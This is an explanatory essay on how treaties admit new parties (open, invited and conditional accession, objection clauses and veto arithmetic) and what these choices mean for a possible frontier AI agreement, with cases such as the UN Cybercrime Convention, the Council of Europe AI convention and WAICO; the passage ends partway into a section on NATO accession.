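# How treaties admit new parties: open, invited, negotiated and conditional accession, and the options for a frontier AI agreement

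## What an accession clause does

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Treaties with many members usually admit states that had no part in writing them. These states join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification (the act by which a state that has signed a treaty confirms that it accepts it). The accession clause is usually near the end of the treaty and can be as short as a sentence. It determines which states can join later, whether existing members have a say, what a new member must accept or do, and when its obligations begin. A treaty to limit or monitor the most advanced AI models would also need an accession clause, unless every state that mattered joined at the start.

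### From signature to obligation

After a conference adopts a treaty's text, representatives of the states that helped negotiate it can sign it. In most modern multilateral treaties, signing doesn't yet make a state a party. It shows that the state intends to become one, and in the meantime the state must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, under Article 18 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies the rules on how treaties work.

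The government then seeks whatever approval its own constitution requires. People often call this domestic step ratification too, which confuses it with the international act of the same name. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains that a vote in parliament does not bind the state internationally until the government also deposits an instrument of ratification. The instrument is a document, signed by the head of state, head of government or foreign minister, that names the treaty and unambiguously declares that the state will carry it out.

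Depositing means delivering that document to the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty, receives the instruments and notifies the parties. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 550 treaties. The role is deliberately clerical. Under Article 77 of the Vienna Convention, the depositary checks that an instrument is in proper form and refers any disagreement with a state to the other states. None of the functions it lists allows a depositary to reject a state as untrustworthy. If the members want screening, they have to write it into the treaty and give the task to somebody else.

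A state that accedes skips signature and does everything in one step, by depositing an instrument of accession. (If a state that never signed sends in a "ratification", the Secretary-General simply treats it as an accession.)

A state can consent to a treaty years before the treaty binds it. A treaty first enters into force when it meets its own threshold, typically a number of deposited instruments, and then separately for each state that joins later. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986) enters into force thirty days after the thirty-fifth state deposits its instrument, and for each later state thirty days after that state's own deposit. It is not in force because fewer than thirty-five states have deposited. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a stricter threshold, which requires 44 named states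 to ratify it. Many states have deposited their consent, but the United Nations' *Treaties Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) still lists it as not in force. Those states are "contracting states" rather than "parties", because a party is a state that has consented and for which the treaty is in force.

Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a state that joins a treaty already in force is bound by default from the day of deposit. Most treaties set a delay instead. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a new member's obligations start on the first day of the month after the sixtieth day following deposit. The delay is useful because the deposit itself creates the legal tie, whether or not the existing parties have heard about it. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the Vienna Convention, stated this in its commentary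 to the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), citing an International Court of Justice judgment that took the same view of a similar kind of deposit. Without a waiting period, the existing parties can therefore owe duties to a state that they don't yet know has joined.

### The three routes in Article 15

Article 15 of the Vienna Convention recognises accession in three situations:

- The treaty provides for it.
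- The treaty doesn't provide for it, but other evidence establishes that the negotiating states had agreed that the state could accede.
- All the parties agree to it later.

In practice, the first matters far more than the other two. The second covers cases where the states agreed to allow accession but didn't put this in an article, so a state relying on the agreement has to prove it. The third is a way of amending the treaty, as the Commission concedes in its commentary. The Commission listed it separately because parties can agree informally to invite a state, without concluding a formal amending treaty. Its example was the effort in the 1960s to open old League of Nations treaties to more states.

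Article 15 does not require a treaty to be in force before states can accede to it. The Commission's tentative draft of 1951 allowed accession only after entry into force, unless the treaty provided otherwise, and one of its later rapporteurs, Gerald Fitzmaurice, wanted to keep that rule. Another, Hersch Lauterpacht, had found that states were mostly doing the opposite, and he argued that many treaties might never enter into force without accessions to help them reach the required number of parties. His view prevailed, but negotiators can still choose the older rule for their own treaty, as the drafters of the Test-Ban Treaty did. States can sign that treaty today but cannot accede until it is in force.

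### When the treaty has no accession clause

If a treaty has no accession clause, and there is no proof that the negotiators agreed to allow accession anyway, a state can join only by the third route. Every party must consent, so any one of them can block the newcomer. The Permanent Court of International Justice had already taken this position in 1926, in a case about German interests in Polish Upper Silesia, when it refused to presume a right of accession to an armistice convention that did not provide for one.

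The drafters of the Vienna Convention considered a looser rule. In a 1962 report to the United Nations International Law Commission, the British jurist Humphrey Waldock proposed that two-thirds of the states concerned could admit a new member to a multilateral treaty drawn up at an ordinary conference. A state that said nothing for twelve months would count as consenting. If a state objected and lost the vote, the treaty would not apply between it and the new member. Waldock also proposed a presumption that any state invited to the original conference had a right to accede. For treaties among a small group of states, he kept the requirement of unanimous consent.

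The Commission went further still that year, adopting by majority a text that opened "general multilateral treaties" to every state unless the treaty provided otherwise. Some governments wanted more, including a rule that would override restrictive clauses in existing treaties, while others objected to any presumption of openness. The Commission voted on several proposals in 1965 but adopted none, and in 1966 it gave up on a general rule, concluding that opinion was too divided. Article 15 therefore includes neither a two-thirds vote nor a presumption in favour of anyone.

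Amending the treaty may be one way round a single party's veto. The Commission's draft expressly counted an amendment as a possible source of a right to accede, so where a treaty's amendment article lets a majority bind every party, that majority could presumably add an accession clause later. But this only moves the drafting problem to the amendment article, and it's a poor substitute for settling accession at the start. This is relevant to draft AI treaties, some of which may have no accession article.

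### Five questions to put to any clause

Accession clauses differ a great deal in wording, but five questions bring out what each one does.

1. **Who is eligible?** It may be any state, the states of a region, or the members of some other treaty. Only parties to the UN climate convention could join the Kyoto Protocol, for instance.
2. **Who decides?** Often nobody does, and the state lets itself in by depositing an instrument. Elsewhere the decision lies with an organ of the treaty or with the existing parties.
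3. **On what terms?** The newcomer may take the text as it stands, or may have to accept or do something extra.
4. **When is the state bound?** This is the date on which the treaty enters into force for that state.
5. **Towards whom?** Usually the answer is all the other parties, but not always.

Article 41 of the International Sugar Agreement of 1992 is a good example of an accession clause. The United Nations' handbook for treaty drafters, *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), reproduces the article, which is four sentences long.

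| Words of Article 41 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "by the Governments of all states" | Who is eligible? | Any state |
| "upon conditions established by the council" | Who decides? | The council, the agreement's governing body |
| "together with its votes as laid down in the conditions" | On what terms? | Those the council sets, including the newcomer's voting strength |
| "by the deposit of an instrument of accession" | When is the state bound? | On deposit, unless another article sets a later date |
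| (no words) | Towards whom? | All the other parties, by default |

The clause begins like open accession, but six words then give the council control over admission. Article 41 sets no limit on the conditions the council may impose. It also requires the acceding government to state in its instrument that it accepts them all. This is useful drafting, because a depositary who can't judge a state's fitness to join can easily check for that statement.

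Small differences in wording can greatly change the answer to the second question. Under a 2003 agreement on railways in the Arab Mashreq, which the same United Nations handbook quotes, a state from outside the UN's Western Asia commission needs the approval of every commission member that is a party, and approval counts only once all their notifications have arrived. Any of those members can therefore block an accession by not replying, whereas Waldock's twelve-month rule would have treated their silence as consent. States from outside the commission that have already joined the railway agreement get no vote on later applicants.

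### Reservations, provisional application and conditions

A reservation is a unilateral statement by which a state, on signing or joining a treaty, excludes or modifies the legal effect of some provision for itself. Reservations therefore affect the terms of entry, and many treaties, including the Rome Statute and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, forbid them outright. They are also the reason for the fifth question. Under Article 20 of the Vienna Convention, a state that objects to another's reservation can declare that the treaty will not be in force between the two of them. State A may then be a party towards State X but not towards State Y, while X and Y remain bound to each other. An objection had this effect automatically in the Commission's draft, but the final text requires the objecting state to declare it definitely, which favours keeping states in.

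A reservation needs every party's acceptance if the treaty was negotiated by a limited number of states and applying it whole between all the parties was an essential condition of each one's consent. But a party that doesn't object within twelve months of being notified of a reservation normally counts as having accepted it, so even the members of a small treaty have to monitor reservations.

Provisional application means carrying out a treaty, or part of one, before being formally bound by it. A state can begin quickly, but the commitment is weak because the state can usually end it just by giving notice. Under the International Cocoa Agreement of 1993, a government could apply the treaty provisionally if the council had already set its conditions of accession but it had not yet been able to deposit its instrument. Commodity agreements rely heavily on such arrangements. According to the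 United Nations handbook, five of the six cocoa agreements since 1972 had still not definitively entered into force by 2003.

The remaining distinction is between entry conditions, which a state must meet before it becomes a party, and post-entry obligations, which it must meet by a deadline afterwards. Under the 2000 protocol on children in armed conflict, a state must deposit, with its ratification or accession, a binding declaration of the minimum age at which it accepts volunteers into its armed forces. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must declare its weapons and production facilities within thirty days after the convention enters into force for it.

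A state that leaves out the declaration on recruitment hasn't met the requirements for accession, and the other parties can insist on the declaration before treating the state as a member. A state that misses the chemical weapons deadline, however, is already a party with a party's rights, and the others have to deal with a breach. An entry condition therefore gives them more leverage, but how much depends on who checks it. A depositary can confirm that a declaration came with the instrument of accession, but has no means of confirming that the declaration is true.

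### Easy entry and screened entry

In 1962 Waldock described the problem as reconciling the sovereign rights of the existing parties with the widest possible participation, and that problem remains. Easy entry adds members quickly, needs no meetings, gives no single government a veto, and helps a new treaty reach the number of parties it needs to enter into force. Screened entry protects what the members have agreed, because they can examine a state before they owe it anything. That protection can be worth having even when a treaty's rules are fairly general because, as Waldock noted, once a treaty links two states, clauses giving a court jurisdiction over their disputes may also come into play, sometimes from other instruments.

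Open accession can put members in treaty relations with a state they would never have chosen. If approval must be unanimous, one member can keep out a state that all the others want, even for reasons that have nothing to do with the treaty.

Waldock's compromise was to admit the newcomer by a two-thirds vote and let objectors decline treaty relations with it. This is attractive where a treaty consists of duties between pairs of states, such as extraditing suspects or recognising each other's licences. It does much less for a treaty whose central duty can't be divided, such as a ban on producing a weapon, because a state can't stop production towards some parties and continue it towards others. An objector might escape a few reciprocal duties, such as admitting the newcomer's inspectors, but it would still be bound by the same ban and rely on the newcomer to keep it.

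## Treaties open to every state

Under an open accession clause, a state becomes a party by delivering a document, without a vote by existing members. Treaties kept by the UN Secretary-General now usually work this way. The United Nations treaty handbook notes that these treaties generally allow all states to sign, and treats narrower clauses as exceptions. For example, only members and associates of the UN's Economic Commission for Europe can join a 1998 agreement on vehicle regulations.

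### From a government's decision to the binding date

The formal steps can be quick. Vietnam's president decided to ratify the UN Convention against Cybercrime on 7 April 2026, and the country's ambassador handed over the instrument of ratification in New York on 17 April, according to WVR's *Vietnam submits instrument of Ratification for Hanoi Convention against Cybercrime* (2026). Vietnam ratified rather than acceded because it had already signed the convention, but an acceding state follows the same steps.

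The instrument of accession is short, and one *Model Instrument of Accession* states the whole commitment in a single sentence. The United Nations' *Depositary Guidelines 2010* (2010) also require the date, the place, the signatory's title and any declaration that the treaty makes compulsory. An official seal is optional and can't replace the signature.

The Secretary-General's staff apply these rules strictly. According to the United Nations' *Summary of Practice of the Secretary-General as Depositary of Multilateral Treaties* (1999), they reject an instrument in which a government states only that it "intends to accede". They also reject one signed by a trade minister, unless the head of state, head of government or foreign minister certifies that this minister can bind the state. If a government hands its instrument to the UN office in Geneva, it counts as deposited only when it reaches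 New York.

The Secretary-General puts incomplete instruments on hold. A 1980 convention on inhumane conventional weapons required each joining state to accept at least two of its three protocols, and he held back instruments from states that hadn't specified which protocols they accepted. He has been more flexible about dates. A 1956 convention against slavery was open for accession "after 1 July 1957", but he accepted Cambodia's instrument on 12 June 1957 because the negotiating record supported a generous reading and the convention was meant to become universal.

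If the instrument is in order, the date of deposit is the day it arrived, even if the checks take several more days. The Secretary-General then notifies the other states, and since April 2010 has done so by posting the notice online instead of sending it on paper. The treaty's waiting period runs from the date of deposit, and under the Cybercrime Convention it will be thirty days once the convention is in force.

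### Who counts as a state

A depositary can't reject a state as unfit to join, but it must check that the applicant is a state. Statehood is obvious for a UN member, but for some other applicants it has been among the most contentious questions in diplomacy. Drafters have used two wordings to deal with this.

One wording opens the treaty to "all States" or "any State" without further conditions, as in the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines. The other, known as the "Vienna formula", lists memberships that qualify a state to join. Article 81 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, for instance, opens that treaty to members of the UN, its specialised agencies (such as the World Health Organization) or the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also admits parties to the Statute of the International Court of Justice and any other state the UN General Assembly invites.

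The Vienna formula came out of the Cold War. A permanent member of the Security Council could keep an applicant out of the UN and the Statute of the International Court of Justice, but it had no veto in the specialised agencies, so several of the blocked states joined those instead. By counting agency membership, drafters let in more states than a clause for UN members only would have, but fewer than "all States" might have. According to the United Nations handbook on final clauses, the formula was meant to spare negotiators a dispute over East Germany, North Korea and North Vietnam. The criterion looked technical but had a political result, because in the 1960s West Germany and South Korea, which were also outside the UN, qualified through the agencies and their communist counterparts didn't.

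When a treaty was open to "all States", it fell to the Secretary-General to decide whether a disputed territory was a state, and he repeatedly declined. He said that the decision was outside his competence and that he could apply the wording only if the General Assembly gave him a complete list of states. Instead, he received an understanding on 14 December 1973 that he would follow the Assembly's practice and, where advisable, ask its opinion before accepting a signature or an instrument. The Assembly's practice means unequivocal signs in its resolutions that it considers a territory a state. In November 1973, for example, it had invited Guinea-Bissau and North Vietnam to the conference on the law of the sea and expressly called them states.

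Other UN bodies have settled some of the remaining cases. The Cook Islands govern themselves, but New Zealand was responsible for their foreign affairs and defence, and for years the Secretary-General did not regard them as independent. After the World Health Organization admitted them in 1984 and other agencies followed, he accepted that they could join "all States" treaties. He applied the same reasoning to Niue in 1994. The Marshall Islands had to wait until December 1990, when the Security Council determined that the UN trusteeship over them had ended.

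Taiwan is the most important case for AI because its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. The Secretary-General refuses Taiwan's instruments, following the Assembly's 1971 resolution that recognised the People's Republic as the only legitimate representative of China at the UN. If an agreement to control compute (AI chips and the calculations done on them) used the words "all States" and made the Secretary-General its depositary, it could not admit the authorities that govern those factories. Drafters can avoid this by naming other kinds of member. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lists self-governing associated states and certain territories alongside states, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) accepts "separate customs territories", which is how Taiwan joined it in 2002. It is unclear whether China would agree to such wording in a security treaty.

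A different Cold War solution was to appoint more than one depositary. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 named the British, Soviet and American governments, so a government that one of them didn't recognise could deposit its instrument with another. The Secretary-General now refuses to share the role, partly because two depositaries might treat the same instrument differently.

The Vienna formula can also go wrong when a state's UN membership is in dispute. The 1992 climate convention uses a version of the formula. After Yugoslavia broke up, the government in Belgrade claimed to continue the old state and its UN seat, and the Secretary-General accepted its signature in 1992 and its ratification in 1997. In 2000 Belgrade dropped the claim and entered the UN as a new member. On this view, the country had not been a UN member when it signed or ratified, so the Secretary-General voided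 both acts and it had to accede in March 2001. By then, the other parties had counted it as a party to the convention for more than three years.

### The UN Cybercrime Convention

The 1973 understanding made the Vienna formula largely unnecessary, and recent drafters have mostly opened treaties to "all States" instead. One example is the Cybercrime Convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Article 64 lets all states sign until 31 December 2026 and lets any state accede, with no closing date. The European Union and similar regional organisations can join if at least one of their member states has done so, and they must declare which of the convention's subjects fall within their powers. Applicants need no one's approval, and a new party has treaty relations with all the others.

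The UN cybercrime convention gained signatures quickly. Seventy-two states and organisations signed at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, and by July 2026 the United Nations' official status list, *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*, showed 79. They included the State of Palestine, which is not a UN member, and North Korea, which other governments accuse of using its own hackers to steal cryptocurrency. Thirteen more states, among them India, Indonesia and Norway, signed between 22 and 25 September, according to the log in the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. The UN holds its annual treaty event in late September because leaders are then in New York for the General Assembly. The first ten of these events brought in 1,591 signatures, ratifications and similar acts, the Secretary-General told governments in the United Nations' *Multilateral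 Treaty Framework* (2011).

Ratification has been much slower. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reported that, as of 4 December 2026, the convention had 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to enter into force. The United States has not signed. Russia, which first proposed the treaty, planned to submit it to its parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

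The three states that have ratified are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, and their reservations appear in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*. As the convention permits, all three opted out of the clause that lets one party take another to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also excluded Articles 14 to 16 as contrary to Islamic law and its own legislation. Those articles cover online child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Existing members had no chance to bargain over Qatar's terms before it deposited its instrument, although other states can now object to the reservation.

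### Joining without binding everyone

Some treaties let any state join but allow existing members to decline treaty relations with a new party. The most important drafting choice is whether the treaty applies between the newcomer and an existing member that does nothing.

The Hague Apostille Convention of 1961 replaces the slow certification of foreign documents, such as birth certificates and court records, with a single standard certificate called an apostille. Under Article 12, the convention takes effect between a state that accedes and every existing party except those that object within six months of being notified. India acceded in 2004. Germany objected, so the convention never took effect between the two, and Indian documents for use in Germany still had to go through the older checks. The Netherlands and Spain also objected but later withdrew their objections, and the convention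 then took effect between them and India without any action by India. India was among the states that objected when China joined in 2023.

The Hague Child Abduction Convention of 1980 obliges a country to return a child whom a parent has wrongfully taken there. Article 38 allows any state to accede, but the accession takes effect only towards parties that declare that they accept it. If a party says nothing, the convention does not apply between it and the new state. Russia acceded in 2011, and more than a decade later the United States had still not accepted its accession. An American parent whose child had been taken to Russia therefore could not use the convention to get the child back, even though both countries were parties.

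The stricter default makes sense because a court that returns a child relies on the other country's courts to treat the child properly. But it requires a separate declaration for each pair of countries, and governments can be slow to make them. Acceptance became even harder in Europe after 2014, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the EU, rather than its individual member states, must decide whether to accept a new party.

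Article XIII of the WTO's founding agreement has a similar device, although the WTO is not an open treaty, since every newcomer negotiates its terms. Either the newcomer or an existing member can refuse to apply the WTO agreements to the other. An existing member must give notice of this before the members approve the newcomer's terms. The United States gave notice against Russia in December 2011 because a 1974 American law, the Jackson-Vanik amendment, prevented it from granting Russia the unconditional equal treatment that WTO rules require. Russia gave notice in return. It became a member in August 2012, and for four months the two countries had no WTO obligations to each other. Congress changed the law that December, and both sides withdrew their notices.

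| Clause | What an unwilling member must do | Result of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Apostille Convention, Article 12 | Object within six months | Treaty applies between the two |
| Child Abduction Convention, Article 38 | Nothing | Treaty doesn't apply between the two |
| WTO agreement, Article XIII | Give notice before members approve the newcomer's terms | Treaty applies between the two |

In the WTO, the device also makes the admission decision somewhat easier. A government with a problem of its own, as the United States had with Jackson-Vanik, can decline to apply the agreement to the applicant and let the other members go ahead. Otherwise, it would have to block the applicant or accept obligations it can't meet.

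### Where the device stops working

All three clauses concern duties owed to one country at a time, the kind that suited Waldock's compromise. A German registrar can reject an Indian apostille and accept a Japanese one. Parts of the Cybercrime Convention work the same way. Vietnam has declared that it will treat the convention as a legal basis for extradition only with parties that do the same, which does not affect the other parties' dealings with one another.

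A ban on building something can't be split up like this. Suppose states A, B and C have agreed not to train AI models above a certain size, D accedes, and A objects. A must still stay below the limit because it owes this to B and C, so D gets the full benefit of A's restraint. D must also stay below the limit because of its duty to B and C. The objection doesn't change what anyone may build, but it may leave A worse off, because A has no treaty relations with D and so may have no standing to complain if D cheats.

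International lawyers have long treated such duties as a separate class. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a party can suspend its performance of a treaty if a serious breach by another party radically changes the position of every party. The drafters had disarmament treaties in mind, where cheating by one party can undermine the whole treaty. But this remedy is available only after a breach, and a state that uses it gives up on the ban, so it does not replace a decision about whom to admit.

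An AI agreement would probably contain some duties that a member can owe to some members and not others, such as supplying chips or sharing the results of safety tests. An objection clause like the Apostille Convention's could sensibly cover those duties, so that no member had to send sensitive material to a newcomer it distrusted. The same clause would give members a false sense of protection if it covered the limit on training, because a member can't observe that limit toward only some of the others.

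### The case for open entry

Treaties open to every state can attract almost all of them. The Convention on the Rights of the Child has 196 parties, more than the UN has members, even though the United States has never ratified it. Its "any State" wording allowed the Cook Islands, Niue, the Holy See and Palestine to join, none of which is a UN member. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, including the same four. The only UN members outside it are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan.

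Treaties probably couldn't reach these numbers if each entry needed unanimous approval. Some members would have voted against Palestine, for example, and a single vote would have been enough to keep it out. Near-universal membership also makes a rule harder to dismiss as something a few powerful countries imposed on the rest. This would matter for an agreement on frontier AI (the most capable models), because only a few countries build these models and their use affects many others.

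An open clause speeds up joining less than it seems to. The Convention on the Rights of the Child entered into force within ten months of its adoption, but the Cybercrime Convention, with an equally open clause, had three ratifications after more than a year. Under an open clause, a state doesn't have to wait for other members' approval, but it may still have to wait for its own parliament, which often takes longer, particularly if the treaty requires new criminal laws.

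### The case against

An obvious objection to open treaties is that nobody screens the states that join. Some will join in good faith and then be unable to do what they promised. According to the United Nations handbook, the Secretary-General warned in 2000 that many countries lacked the expertise and resources to participate fully in treaties, especially those that need national legislation. Other states may join without intending to comply, or change their minds later. The usual example is North Korea, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and later built nuclear weapons.

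A less obvious drawback is that new members help decide how the treaty develops. Governments are already arguing over the future of the Cybercrime Convention, which isn't yet in force. In January 2026 they failed to agree on rules of procedure for the conference of its parties, mainly because of a dispute over the role of non-governmental groups (Anjum and Abdalla 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). Several have also proposed a supplementary protocol with new offences. China would criminalise the deliberate spread of false information using AI. Russia's draft covers extremism, offences involving historical content and the criminal use of AI, and has a catch-all for other harmful acts committed through computer systems. The EU, Norway, Britain and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law first.

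The convention has some protection against a takeover of this kind. Its conference can't consider adopting a protocol until there are 60 parties, adoption requires a two-thirds majority if consensus fails, and a protocol binds only the parties that join it. A government that dislikes a protocol can stay out of it, but can't stop states that would vote for one from joining the convention. Governments that prefer a narrow convention therefore have a reason to ratify early and in large numbers. The current signatories include most of the governments on both sides of the argument.

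An open clause also doesn't guarantee that the most important states will join. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, although each could join by depositing an instrument in New York and no member could stop it. A few states staying out of a treaty on children's rights does limited damage to the other members. But if a treaty bans a weapon or the training of the largest AI models, one absent state that is able to do what the treaty bans can matter more than a hundred members that are not.

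## Admission by decision of existing members

Many treaties let their existing members choose who joins. A newcomer can deposit its instrument of accession only after the members, or an organ acting for them, have invited it or approved its admission.

Under two recent AI instruments, existing members decide whether to admit a new one. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention requires the consent of every party. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body that China initiated, can admit a state by a two-thirds majority if its members fail to reach consensus.

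### Article 31 of the Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence aims to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention doesn't limit how capable a model may be.

Council members can sign and ratify the convention without asking anyone. So can the EU and the 11 non-member states that helped draft it: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Any other state, such as China, India, Brazil or South Korea, needs an invitation under Article 31. A note by the Council of Europe (2025) explains the procedure, which comes down to six steps:

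1. The applicant's foreign minister, or a diplomat acting on the government's instructions, sends a request to the Council's Secretary General. The Committee of Ministers, where all 46 members have a seat, could invite a state unprompted, but by custom the state asks first.
2. The Council's secretariat consults every Council member, including those that haven't joined the convention, and every party from outside the Council.
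3. A working group on legal co-operation examines the request. All the parties to the convention must consent to the invitation.
4. The Committee of Ministers votes. The invitation needs two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all the seats, and every party that has a seat must vote for it.
5. The secretariat notifies the state of the invitation, which is valid for five years.
6. The state deposits its instrument in Strasbourg. The convention enters into force for it on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so a state that deposits on 10 March becomes a party on 1 July.

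Article 31 requires unanimity twice. The first requirement, at the consultation, matters because some parties, such as the EU or a non-member state like Japan, will have no seat on the Committee and can refuse a newcomer only at that stage.

Council members that are not parties to the convention can also block an invitation. If all 46 members vote, an invitation needs 31 votes, so 16 votes against are enough to defeat it even when every party is in favour. The EU's 27 member states, none of which has signed the convention individually, could do this together.

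Article 31 lists no criteria for choosing among applicants. The nearest thing to a criterion is the preamble's mention of extending cooperation to other states that share the same values (Council of Europe, *Convenția-cadru a Consiliului Europei privind inteligența artificială și drepturile omului*, Romanian translation). A party can therefore refuse an applicant for any reason, or without giving one.

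The parties also decide whether to admit a state before they know exactly what it will do. The convention covers public authorities directly, but each party declares how it will handle private companies, which develop most advanced AI. Norway will apply the convention's main principles and obligations to companies, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures", according to the declarations in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. An invited state can leave this choice until it deposits its instrument, up to five years after the invitation.

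### No invitations yet

The Committee can't invite anyone until the convention is in force, which requires ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council members. In October 2026, Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories and a single ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) recorded on 15 May 2026. The EU counts towards the five but isn't a Council member, so the convention needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council members.

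Fifteen of the 21 signatories are Council members, among them Britain, Switzerland and Ukraine, so the threshold is within reach. But states that need an invitation can't help to reach it. Lauterpacht argued for allowing accession before entry into force to address this problem. Even if South Korea decided tomorrow to join, it would have to wait for four more signatories to ratify.

Six of the 11 states that took part in the drafting haven't signed, but they will still be able to sign and ratify after entry into force without anyone's consent. Taking part in the negotiations therefore gave states a lasting advantage, apart from any influence over the text.

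The best evidence on how this kind of clause works is the 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime, an older Council treaty with an almost identical accession article. It has around 80 parties, more than 30 of them from outside the Council. Brazil was invited in December 2019 and acceded in November 2022. A unanimity rule evidently doesn't stop a treaty from growing when existing members gain from each new party. Members of this treaty do gain, because police in one country often need evidence that is in another.

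The Budapest Convention has had few hard cases, though. Russia and China, the two states whose applications were most likely to provoke a veto, never applied. Russia could have signed without an invitation while it was a member of the Council of Europe, until 2022, but chose not to. China supported the UN convention instead.

### WAICO

On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the agreement to create WAICO and became its founding members, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more states signed two weeks later, among them Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with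 Foreign Representatives* (2026). Georgia has also signed the Council of Europe's convention, so its government evidently considers the two memberships compatible.

Cao and Sun (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that by 9 November there were 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement.

According to an analysis by Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, Article 10 of the agreement opens membership to all states and sets no criteria. The organisation's Council, in which every member has a vote, approves applications. The article therefore resembles an open clause, but the approval requirement makes it admission by decision, with even less guidance for members than the Council of Europe's preamble gives.

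Under Article 7, at least two-thirds of all members must attend, and they try to reach consensus. If they can't, a decision needs two-thirds of the members "present and voting". The table shows what this means for organisations of three sizes, if everyone who attends votes.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed when only a quorum attends | Votes needed when all attend | Votes against that block when all attend |
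|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras says that 13 votes would carry a decision among 29 members. But with 20 members present, a two-thirds majority is 14. Thirteen would be enough only if one of the 20 abstained, assuming, as is usual, that an abstention doesn't count as voting. He also warns that one vote could carry a decision in an organisation of three members. With two members present, both would have to vote in favour unless one abstained.

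His broader worry about the early months is reasonable. The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, and the Council could then start approving applicants while dozens of signatories were still waiting for their parliaments to approve ratification. Those signatories could still join by ratifying, but until they did, the first three members could decide who else came in without them. A government that cares who joins therefore has a reason to ratify early.

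Even later, a minority of the members could admit a state if only a quorum attended (14 of 29 members, or 18 of 38). This is a small risk for an organisation devoted mainly to cooperation and training. In a treaty with inspectors and confidential declarations, members would probably want the threshold to be a share of the whole membership, so that a poorly attended meeting couldn't admit anyone.

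### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group that aims to secure the supply chains for AI, including chips and minerals. It works through political declarations rather than a treaty, so it has no accession clause. India joined by signing the group's San Francisco Declaration, according to Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative* (2026).

Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, told reporters in June 2026 that the group had 24 members. He said it would keep expanding "in a way that we think makes sense for the group" (IANS, *AI security*, 2026). That leaves the choice of new members to the current member governments and, presumably, to the United States above all.

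An arrangement like this is quick, because a new partner only has to sign, with no parliamentary ratification. It also makes it hard to tell who is a member. Helberg counted 24 members and 35 countries that had signed a joint statement on AI, while Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) counted only ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration. This uncertainty does little harm in a group that runs projects such as a logistics platform in Panama. An agreement with binding limits would need an exact list of members, because inspectors have to know which states must let them in.

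### The arithmetic of a veto

If admission requires unanimity, every member has a veto, and each new member adds another one. Suppose each member blocks a given applicant with a probability of 2%, and suppose the members decide independently. The chance that nobody blocks is 0.98 multiplied by itself once for each member:

- With 10 members it is 82%.
- With 29 members, the number that first signed the WAICO agreement, it is 56%.
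- With 38 members it is 46%.

In a treaty with 193 parties, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, an applicant's chance of admission would be about 2%. For an applicant to have a 90% chance with 38 members, each member's probability of blocking would have to be below 0.3%.

But governments don't decide independently. Most applicants offend nobody, and a few offend several members at once, often for the same reason. Suppose instead that nine applicants in ten face no opposition, and that each member has a 20% chance of blocking the tenth. Each member still blocks 2% of applicants on average, yet about 90% of applicants now get in, whether the treaty has 10 members or 38. A contested applicant's chance of admission is 11% with 10 members and roughly one in 5,000 with 38.

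The second model is probably closer to reality, and it fits the Budapest Convention, which has grown steadily without having to decide on its most contentious potential applicants. Under this model, a high overall admission rate is a poor guide to the cases that matter most. A frontier AI treaty could admit a hundred states with few data centres but fail to admit the one state with many.

Neither model includes bargaining. The applicant and the other members value each member's consent, so a government with no strong objection may still withhold it to see what they will offer. In that case, the probability of blocking rises with the applicant's importance instead of being fixed.

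### Sweden's wait to join NATO

Article 10 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding treaty of 1949, allows the parties to invite another European state "by unanimous agreement" if it can further the treaty's principles and contribute to the security of the North Atlantic area. In practice, the allies' leaders first agree to admit the state, and then each ally has to ratify an accession protocol, which in many countries involves a vote in parliament. One ally can hold up the process at either stage.

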